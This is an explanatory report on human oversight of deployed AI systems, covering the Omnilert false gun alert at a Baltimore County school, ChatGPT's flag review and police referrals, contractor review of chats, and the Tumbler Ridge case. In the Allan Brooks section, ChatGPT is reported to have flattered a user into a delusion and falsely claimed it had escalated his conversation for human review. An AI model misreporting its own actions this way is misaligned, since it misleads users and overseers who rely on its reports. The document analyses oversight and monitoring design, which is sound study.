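# Human oversight of deployed AI systems: who reviews them, how, and why practice is inconsistent

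## What human oversight of a deployed AI system means

Human oversight of a deployed AI system means that people watch the system while it is in use and step in when it errs or someone misuses it. Examples include a doctor checking what software has marked on a scan, an employee reading a flagged chat, and a volunteer removing machine-written text from a website. Oversight arrangements differ greatly in who watches, how much they see, and what they can do when something goes wrong.

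On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school's cameras send images to Omnilert, a program that searches them for objects resembling guns. At 7:04 p.m., the program flagged an image of Allen for a person to review. According to a lawsuit by Allen and three other students, it put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent (Matthews 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

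Staff at the company behind Omnilert, who saw the image first, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district "within seconds," a spokesperson told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. By 7:06, two of the district's safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed the alert and canceled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

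The district reviewed the alert in about two minutes and reached the right answer. But the principal had also received the alert, for information only, and at 7:17 reported it to the police officer attached to the school. That officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the chip bag. The state's inspector general for education later investigated. The Banner reported that the principal had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police before noticing that the alert had been cancelled.

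### The definition

Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighboring fields have tried to define human oversight, partly because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work is often distributed across several people or organizations, and it is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

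Oversight is deliberate only if someone has given the overseer the role and trained them for it, so a bystander who happens to spot an error is not overseeing the system. At Kenwood, the safety officials had that role and the principal did not.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong until the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. This is difficult because the cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The Kenwood principal failed to notice the cue. The cancellation had gone out, but the inspector general found that a person enlarging the image on a phone could easily overlook the message.

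Intervening requires knowing when to act and having the power to act. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring an automated system, evaluating its decisions and being able to step in. It illustrates the lack of that power with the British exam season of 2020, when the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied, so its role did not meet this definition.

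The test of effectiveness is the most demanding part because it depends on whether oversight reduced harm, not just on whether a person was present. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, a human takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them by replacing or stopping the system's decision. The highest level is synergy, where person and machine do better together than either would alone, which also requires limiting the damage from people's mistaken interventions. Kenwood's reviewers did well on error detection, but the harm came from a human intervention that nobody had asked for.

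*Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' record of a 2025 research seminar, classes training and good interface design as conditions that oversight needs in order to work, rather than as oversight itself.

### Three layers, and a scan of the head

Gaube and colleagues explain the structure of oversight with a hospital example. An AI tool analyzes CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. Radiologists or emergency doctors use the result to make a diagnosis. The risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or unnecessary treatment. All of this, together with the hospital's protocols and computer systems, is the task layer. The people who oversee this layer form the oversight layer, which their framework divides into at least three layers.

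In real-time oversight, a person reviews individual outputs and corrects errors before they do harm. For example, a radiologist reads the AI-generated report for one patient, sees that it is wrong and corrects it.

Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many cases. A system designer monitors the tool for drift, a gradual change in how well it performs, and retrains it if necessary. A hospital committee might limit the tool to certain groups of patients.

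Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer might respond to patients' reports by ordering the developer to retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues describe this monitoring as real-time, although the patients' reports in their own example would usually arrive after the event. The clearer difference from systemic oversight is that compliance oversight acts on a legal or contractual duty, while systemic oversight responds to a fall in performance.

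Hospitals need more than one of these layers because each leaves a gap. Correcting a single report doesn't fix the tool, and retraining it next month is too late for a patient whose scan is read today. One layer can also inform another, as when a radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake reports it to the developer. That radiologist is both a user and an overseer of the tool. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by defining roles rather than separate individuals, so one person can hold more than one role.

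### Before, during and after an action

People can oversee an AI system's actions before, during or after they happen. They can review an action and approve it before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. They can supervise the system while it acts and stop it if necessary, which is called having a human on the loop. Or they can examine the action afterwards, to correct it or learn from it. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarize, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed to two further choices. People may check every output or only samples, and the check may be compulsory or may happen only when an affected person asks for it.

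The EDPS regards supervision of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind of oversight, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. However, some systems act too fast for this. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that no human can supervise a car's fuel injection in real time. They also warn that approval in advance may be only a formality in a process that is effectively automatic. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, are relevant to this concern. Review afterwards avoids the time pressure, but it repairs the damage only where someone can undo the action, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

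Whether a review counts as "before" or "after" depends on which action is meant. The Kenwood safety officials looked at the image after the software raised its alert but before any police set out. Only the timing relative to the police response mattered, because a false alert harms nobody until someone acts on it.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, terms that laws and standards often treat as interchangeable. They use "control" for operational measures, technical or managerial, that prevent failures and are in place before the system runs or applied while it runs. Programmed limits and shutdown procedures are examples. Oversight, as they define it, takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them or gives people reasons to avoid them in future. Oversight meant to prevent a failure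 also needs some means of control. They call the two together "supervision".

Manheim and Homewood illustrate the difficulty of distinguishing oversight from control with a factory where an automated line makes a product and a human inspector rejects the faulty pieces. If the system is only the line, the inspector oversees it from outside, after the fact. If the system also includes the inspector, the same work is part of its control. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of definition to management, but they insist that management should document it because it can affect how people run the system.

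By this standard, much of what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight would be control, because it includes halting the system and overriding its outputs. Manheim and Homewood themselves soften the distinction with a category of "active oversight," in which a person monitors in real time and triggers a control when necessary. The wider usage fits deployed systems better. If a moderator blocks one post before it appears and takes down another a week later, it would be strange to call only the second oversight. The distinction is still useful for a filter that blocks an output without anyone looking at it, which is control but not human oversight.

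### Who does the work

Some overseers are professional reviewers, who are paid as employees or contractors to judge an AI system's outputs, its decisions or its users' conduct. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated systems flag an account or a conversation, which trained personnel then assess in context. Reviewers escalate difficult cases, or pass them to someone with more expertise or authority. A few end in a referral, which is a report of the user to the police or another outside body.

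Community moderators are volunteers who enforce an online community's rules, including those on AI tools and AI-generated content. Remote operators help machines from a distance. In the driverless-car scenario that Langer and colleagues discuss, one person is responsible for a fleet but does not watch it continuously. The vehicles request help in critical situations but make time-critical decisions themselves.

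Whether users count as overseers is disputed. According to the seminar's summary, patients who talk to a mental health chatbot are not oversight personnel. Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argued at the same seminar for taking "everyday oversight" seriously, because users find and publicize failures that formal audits miss. The word "deliberate" in the definition helps distinguish between kinds of users. Some AI agents, which are systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, ask their users to approve a step before carrying it out. Users who are asked for approval have a role in overseeing the agent, however well or badly they fill it, while someone who complains about a bad answer does not, though the complaint may prompt an overseer to act.

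### Six questions to ask of any deployment

The definition says what oversight is, but comparing one deployment with another takes more specific questions. Kenwood shows what the answers look like.

1. Who has the job of overseeing? This is the assignment. In Baltimore County it belongs to the district's Department of School Safety, after a first look by Omnilert's staff. Far more people than that saw the alert: fifteen received it, five in the school system and ten in the police.

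2. What sets off a review? The trigger at Kenwood was a score above a set threshold. Elsewhere it may be a complaint, a random sample or a request from the system itself.

3. How much do people see? Coverage is the share of the system's activity that a person looks at. The district has connected Omnilert to more than 7,000 cameras, and for this purpose its reviewers see only what the software has flagged. If the software misses a gun, no reviewer gets the chance to catch it. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges, in a separate lawsuit that Matthews describes, that Omnilert missed the gunman's weapon in this way.

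4. By what rule do they decide? The safety officials either validate an alert or cancel it, and a validated alert goes to the police. Whether the picture shows a gun is left to their judgment.

5. What can the overseer do? The officials could cancel the alert, and in the district's procedure that ends the matter. They had no means of stopping a principal from reporting it to an officer anyway.

6. Who checks the overseer? The inspector general opened an investigation after several complaints. The office heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this, because nobody had supplied attendance logs.

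Coverage, the share of outputs that people review, is hard to interpret without knowing how well the trigger selects outputs for review. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when nothing better exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people review a random 10 percent of a system's outputs, recognize 80 percent of the faults among them and correct 90 percent of those. Oversight then corrects about 7 percent of all faults (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.072). If software instead selects a 10 percent that contains 60 percent of the faults, oversight corrects about 43 percent (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.432) with the same amount of human work.

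A trigger can also send reviewers too many items. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases. According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. Matthews notes that the second figure is not exactly a measure of precision, because some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

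### What "ad hoc" means

Oversight is ad hoc when people decide case by case who reviews the system, what triggers a review, how reviewers make decisions, or how their work is checked, instead of setting this in advance. Coverage and the power to intervene describe how much oversight there is, which is a separate matter, so a deployment can have firm rules but very little oversight.

Oversight can rely on professional judgment without being ad hoc. The definition from Gaube and colleagues expressly allows an overseer to act on such judgment. A radiologist who decides each scan on its merits is working within a settled arrangement if the hospital has assigned that role. The oversight would be ad hoc if nobody decided whose judgment counted until a scan was disputed.

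Oversight can also be inconsistent when each operator follows a rule it set in advance, as two Maryland school districts do. Charles County installed Omnilert in the same year as Baltimore County but sends the alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety told The Banner.

Secrecy can make the test hard to apply. Manheim and Homewood offer a five-level maturity scale for AI supervision. At the lowest level, teams do not define their risks, do not clearly understand how their methods address those risks, and publish nothing about the process. The first two failings come close to ad hoc oversight, but a company that publishes nothing may still follow detailed internal rules.

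The available evidence suggests that Baltimore County's oversight was mostly planned in advance. The district had decided who reviews an alert, what triggers the review and what follows from each decision, and the harm came when someone acted outside that procedure. It is less clear whether the district and the police routinely review incidents. They told a county councilman that they do, but the inspector general's investigation began only because people complained.

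## ChatGPT: how conversations come to be read by people

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and nobody at OpenAI reads most of what they type. A conversation reaches a human reader in two main ways. Software may flag it as dangerous or abusive, and trained reviewers then decide what to do about the user. Or it may go to a contractor who rates ChatGPT's replies so OpenAI can improve later versions. OpenAI has disclosed much more about the first than the second.

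### From a flag to a police report

The first safeguard is ChatGPT's own response, which involves no human reader. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that would help someone carry out violence. If a user expresses suicidal intent, the chatbot gives the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI describes this response as built into the model's behavior.

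Separate software scans accounts and conversations for signs of harm. According to OpenAI's April 2026 description, it includes classifiers, which sort material into categories such as threat or no threat, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The company also uses blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI (2025) names a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company also reviews reports from users and from "trusted flaggers", which are organizations that EU governments have approved to report illegal content.

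When the software flags an account or conversation, it goes to a trained reviewer, who reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it and looks for patterns in the user's behavior over time. The context matters because a crime novelist and someone planning an attack can type the same sentence. OpenAI's reviewers have to judge a stranger's intent, unlike the gun-detection reviewers in Baltimore County, who had to identify an object.

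The reviewer may dismiss the flag or give it low priority. If the user's offense warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans any others the user has and tries to prevent new ones. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, the reviewer escalates it.

Staff investigate only a limited subset of cases in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the overall level of risk. Mental health and behavioral experts advise on difficult cases. When staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Much depends on this judgment, as in the case of the flagged user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whom OpenAI did not report.

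OpenAI calls its referral criteria flexible, and a user does not have to mention a target, a weapon and a date to meet them. This is reasonable, because requiring all three would miss people who plan violence without spelling it out. But flexibility also makes the decisions hard to check, and the April account does not list the criteria, so an outsider cannot tell whether two reviewers would decide the same case in the same way. OpenAI has settled most of the rest of the process in advance, including who looks at a flag and what that person may do.

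Users can appeal a ban to OpenAI. In the EU, they can also take some disputes to an out-of-court body under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Appeals can correct unfair bans, but they don't catch cases where a reviewer wrongly dismisses a real threat, because nobody appeals those. The April account describes no way to appeal a referral to the police.

OpenAI sometimes contacts people other than the police. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, which lets them change settings but not read the chats. If the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification, sharing only what they need to keep the teenager safe. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also told linked parents when it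 deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact who would be notified when the user may need support. In June, after news broke that a group of state attorneys general was investigating the company, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT's safeguards direct people to "trusted human contacts". That wording could describe either the promised feature or the chatbot's advice to talk to someone.

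Some newer measures don't need a human reviewer. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, the company may pause the user's account.

### What OpenAI has published about scale

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the figure came without a baseline. OpenAI did not give the total for any earlier quarter, the number of conversations behind the referrals, the countries involved, or the number of cases that led to an arrest.

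OpenAI made 200 referrals in 13 weeks, or about 15 a week. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI refers about one person a week for every 58 million users. That rate is very low, but whether it is too low depends on how many users pose a credible threat, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

OpenAI also said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay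 away from his son.

A referral may have prevented a murder in the Brazilian case, but the case is weak evidence about the 200. The man's detention began around June 20, 54 days before August 13, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the people deciding whether to detain him could not read the exchange in context, as OpenAI's reviewers could.

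OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no count of referrals to police over violence, but it lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. That is nearly 4,900 a week, hundreds of times the rate of police referrals over violence. The difference does little to show which danger is more common, because US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, and hash-matching can recognize a known image without anyone inferring the user's intentions.

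Authorities can also ask the company for user data. In the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 requests for other information (such as account details), and 28 emergency requests.

The EU report for 2025 sorts OpenAI's moderation actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction applied. The figures are hard to interpret because one piece of content can produce several actions, and OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. OpenAI also calculates the median response time for a broad category by taking the median of its subcategories' medians without weighting them by volume, so a rare type of report counts as much as a common one.

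None of this tells the public how many people review flagged chats or how long those chats wait for review. OpenAI's earlier description of the process refers to "a small team" for users who plan to harm others. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a report republished by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. One former member, whom the report calls Sarah, compared the work to reading people's diaries for a living.

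OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The reports are meant to cover how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence, and how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of bans, so the company will decide what the public can check.

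### Why most flags are false alarms

A small team could fall behind even with very accurate software. The reason is arithmetic, and an illustrative example with invented numbers shows it.

Suppose people have 1 billion chats with an AI system in a week, and 100 of them contain a real threat. Screening software catches 90 percent of the real threats and wrongly flags 1 in every 10,000 harmless chats, so it flags 90 real threats and about 100,000 harmless chats. Its precision, the share of flagged chats that contain a real threat, is about 0.09 percent. A reviewer would have to read more than 1,100 flagged chats, on average, to find one threat.

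If each flag takes five minutes to review, 100,000 flags take about 8,300 hours, which is a week's work for about 208 reviewers, each working 40 hours with no breaks or meetings. With only 100 reviewers, 48,000 flags could be read in a week. If the reviewers read flags in random order, they would reach about 43 of the 90 flagged threats that week, and the rest would wait in a growing backlog.

Raising the threshold, the score at which the software flags a chat, reduces false alarms but also makes the software miss more real threats. The table illustrates this trade-off, again with invented numbers.

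| Flagging threshold | Real threats flagged | Real threats missed | False alarms | Precision | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 2 |
| High | 75 | 25 | 10,000 | 0.74% | 21 |
| Medium (the example above) | 90 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 208 |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2,083 |

The lower the threshold, the more false alarms reviewers must check to find each additional threat. Lowering it from very high to high finds 15 more threats and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 600 per threat. Lowering it from medium to low finds only eight more and adds 900,000 false alarms, or 112,500 per threat. Reviewing 112,500 false alarms would take one person about four and a half years of full-time work.

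A company can therefore achieve high precision without good oversight, by flagging only the most blatant cases and missing many others. Precision also depends on how common threats are. If the same billion chats contained 1,000 threats, precision at the medium threshold would rise to about 0.9 percent with no improvement in the software.

The example also helps explain why OpenAI has a second stage of review. Suppose the first reviewers recognize 95 percent of the real threats they see and wrongly escalate only 1 in 1,000 of the false alarms. They would pass on about 86 real threats and 100 harmless cases. If OpenAI reported all of them to the police, most of the people reported would have done nothing dangerous. An expert team can spend hours on each of 186 cases, which would be impractical with 100,000.

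Better detection software would improve every row of the table. OpenAI says it has made ChatGPT better at recognizing warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. If the company's detection tools gained the same ability, they could find more threats without flagging more harmless chats. OpenAI has not published how accurate these tools are, so the real values for the table are unknown.

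The same arithmetic applies to users in distress, who are far more numerous. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure quoted in an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. Almost 1,170 full-time reviewers would be needed to spend five minutes on each of these users, even if the software raised no false alarms. OpenAI has since cautioned that the estimate is uncertain and may change significantly.

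### Allan Brooks and the escalation that never happened

Detection software helps only if its output leads to a review. In 2025, Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, spent about 300 hours in a ChatGPT conversation of more than a million words. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He believed this for around three weeks, then stopped with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

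When Brooks realized what was happening, ChatGPT wrote that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later wrote that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was marked for human review. These statements were false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole conversation and found the statements so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to escalate conversations since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

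A false promise of review is more harmful than silence, because a user who believes that someone is already dealing with the problem has less reason to look for help elsewhere. Brooks still wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chats. Adler found that the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalization settings. People at OpenAI did read about his case, but they worked in customer support, and nobody escalated it to the Trust & Safety team.

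Adler also concluded that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That fits the company's priorities at the time. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hiring more reviewers would not have helped Brooks, because his kind of problem did not trigger a review.

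OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot treats people in distress. The parental alerts and the planned trusted-contact feature partly fill the gap, but the April 2026 account mentions police referrals only for harm to others. For an adult in Brooks's position, it describes crisis resources and a contact chosen beforehand.

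### Project Lily: contractors who rate the replies

Brooks believed that people were reading his conversation when nobody was. Many other users wrongly believe that nobody reads theirs. In September 2026, Cox reported in the technology publication 404 Media that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations under the codename Project Lily. The report drew on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and users' real prompts. Some of those users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself.

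A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, which brings up a user's prompt and sometimes the whole conversation. The contractor reads it, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT has generated. Under the guides, replies should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and should not present ChatGPT as human. They should also avoid sycophancy, ChatGPT's tendency to flatter and agree with users, which was central to what happened to Brooks.

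Project Lily can count as systemic oversight because OpenAI uses the contractors' judgments to correct the model. The review comes too late to help the user whose chat a contractor reads, except that the guides tell contractors to escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns or contain personal information.

OpenAI also uses software to do similar work on far more conversations than a few hundred people could cover. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations, point out where the model went wrong, and quote the evidence. Users apparently could not perceive some of the problems the judges found. Someone still has to decide whether the judges' verdicts are right.

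The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which are details ChatGPT has retained about the person from earlier conversations. The summary can include what they have used the chatbot for and where in the world they may live. Someone who knows the user could recognize them from these details.

Before a conversation reaches a contractor, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter, which is supposed to remove personal information. OpenAI (2025) says the filter can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details, and that it has better precision than competing products. Precision measures how much of what the filter removes is really personal, but a user worried about privacy wants to know how much personal information gets through. OpenAI acknowledges that some does. It warns in its description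 of the filter that the model can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, and may remove too little when it has limited context.

### Whether users know

OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train its models on users' conversations unless they turn this off in the settings, according to *Use of Content for AI Model Training*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas found similar clauses at 288 of the 352 platforms it follows. Users can agree to training without knowing that a person may read their chats, since many probably imagine that only computers are involved. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not expect a contractor to be analyzing their conversations.

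*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. Users can easily miss a help page, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how AI developers handle chat data, identifies privacy policies as the core resource for people who want to know what happens to their conversations.

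The difference matters legally in Europe. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The court held that when an organization collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. It judged this duty from the collecting organization's position, so the duty applies even if the recipient could not work out whose data it is.

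Constantin applies this reasoning to Project Lily. OpenAI can argue that its contractors see no usernames and cannot identify anyone, but on this reading it still had to inform users when it collected their chats. The argument seems sound, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law, which depends on what the company told users at the time and whether a help page is enough. The court was also applying the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble the General Data Protection Regulation that binds companies but are a separate law.

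OpenAI's privacy plans would be hard to reconcile with Project Lily. In a post about its legal dispute with the New York Times over access to users' chats, the company described encryption that would make conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". These features are still in development, so OpenAI is not breaking its promise by running Project Lily. But if they were introduced, hundreds of contractors could not rate conversations that OpenAI could not read, and the company would have to give up this source of ratings or ask users to share their chats.

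Other companies also have people read conversations. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does this for users who have turned on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Google discloses the practice most plainly, while Anthropic lets users choose before anyone reads their chats for this purpose. OpenAI's users have to know about the practice to opt out through its training setting.

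## The Tumbler Ridge account: a flagged user who was not reported to police

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenage ChatGPT user, to the police. Van Rootselaar lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in northern British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself.

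### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days that June, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI identified the account through its abuse detection for "furtherance of violent activities," according to The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). She was 17 at the time, according to a lawsuit summarized in Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

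After human review, OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian authorities because they saw the messages as signs of possible real-world violence. Managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others," and the company says the account did not meet it.

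Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT with a new account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who come back, but it discovered the new account only after her name became public, as its vice president of global policy acknowledged in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

The software could detect violent content on the new account without recognizing that a banned user had written it. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of the chats, asked OpenAI whether the software had ever flagged messages on that account. The company declined to answer, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

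On February 10, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after learning of the attack. The Wall Street Journal made the June decision public about ten days later.

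### The case for and against a report in June 2025

The June messages are easier to recognize as a warning now than they were before the attack, when OpenAI's staff had several days of violent scenarios and no attack to connect them to. Some of the most disturbing evidence did not exist yet, including Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT on the day of the shooting. OpenAI could not see other evidence. She had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, and the RCMP says she had a history of mental health contacts with police, although the Associated Press does not say when they occurred.

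The evidence was scattered, which is a good reason to report. OpenAI had the messages, but only the police could compare them with their own records, visit the family and ask whether there were guns in the house. To justify a report, the reviewers needed only to think that the police were better placed to find out whether Van Rootselaar would attack someone. A ban does little about a dangerous person. It takes away one tool and, unless the company recognizes the user's next account, stops the company from seeing what that person writes.

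The main argument against reporting is that most people who write about gun violence never hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI finds 1,000 users whose messages look equally worrying, and that two of them will go on to attack. If OpenAI reports all 1,000 and the police prevent half the attacks they hear about, they will prevent one attack and contact 998 people who would not have attacked anyone. Many people would accept 998 phone calls or quiet visits to prevent one attack. They might feel differently if officers arrived with guns drawn, as they did for Taki Allen in Baltimore County. The harm done by a mistaken report therefore depends heavily on how the police respond, which OpenAI does not control.

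The other objection is privacy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) warns that low reporting thresholds could expose users to police investigations "or worse" and would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Geist adds that the same standard would presumably apply to text messages, emails and documents stored online. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asking how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state."

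In this case, OpenAI's employees had already read the messages, so the user had lost some privacy before anyone considered a report. But the police can search a home or detain someone, while an employee can only close an account. Users also have reason to fear that a lower threshold for reporting would lead staff to read more chats.

Given what the staff could see, reasonable people could have disagreed about calling the police. The threshold for reporting is harder to defend, because it required a danger to be both real ("credible") and close in time ("imminent"). Someone can be a credible danger for months without being an imminent one. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so a reviewer could have applied "imminent" correctly and still not reported her.

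O'Leary's letter describes the test even more narrowly, as "credible and imminent planning." People can be dangerous before they have a plan. The employees who wanted to call the police may have been judging whether she was dangerous, while the managers judged whether she met the test. If so, discussing the messages further would not have resolved the disagreement.

Geist argues that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and on whether it followed them. This standard protects the company from being judged in hindsight, but it would also excuse a company that followed a bad process.

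### The new criteria

Solomon and other ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa on February 24, 2026. Two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already worked with experts, including law enforcement specialists, to make its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to spell out a target, means and timing. O'Leary also wrote that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

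This admission means that the same messages would now lead to the opposite decision. OpenAI could have reported Van Rootselaar with the detection software and evidence it already had if its rule had been different. But the company reached this conclusion after it knew about the killings, and outsiders cannot repeat the assessment without the full criteria. A fairer test would mix the June messages with similar ones from harmless users and give them to reviewers who did not know which was which. It would also show how many harmless people would be reported to the police under the new criteria. The letter mentions no such test, and OpenAI's later figure of more than 200 referrals in one quarter does not show how many the old threshold would have excluded.

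O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had taken place "several months ago," which suggests that it began before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer. If the new criteria were in force by late 2025, OpenAI could have applied them to old cases in time to warn the police about Van Rootselaar, but it evidently did not reopen her case.

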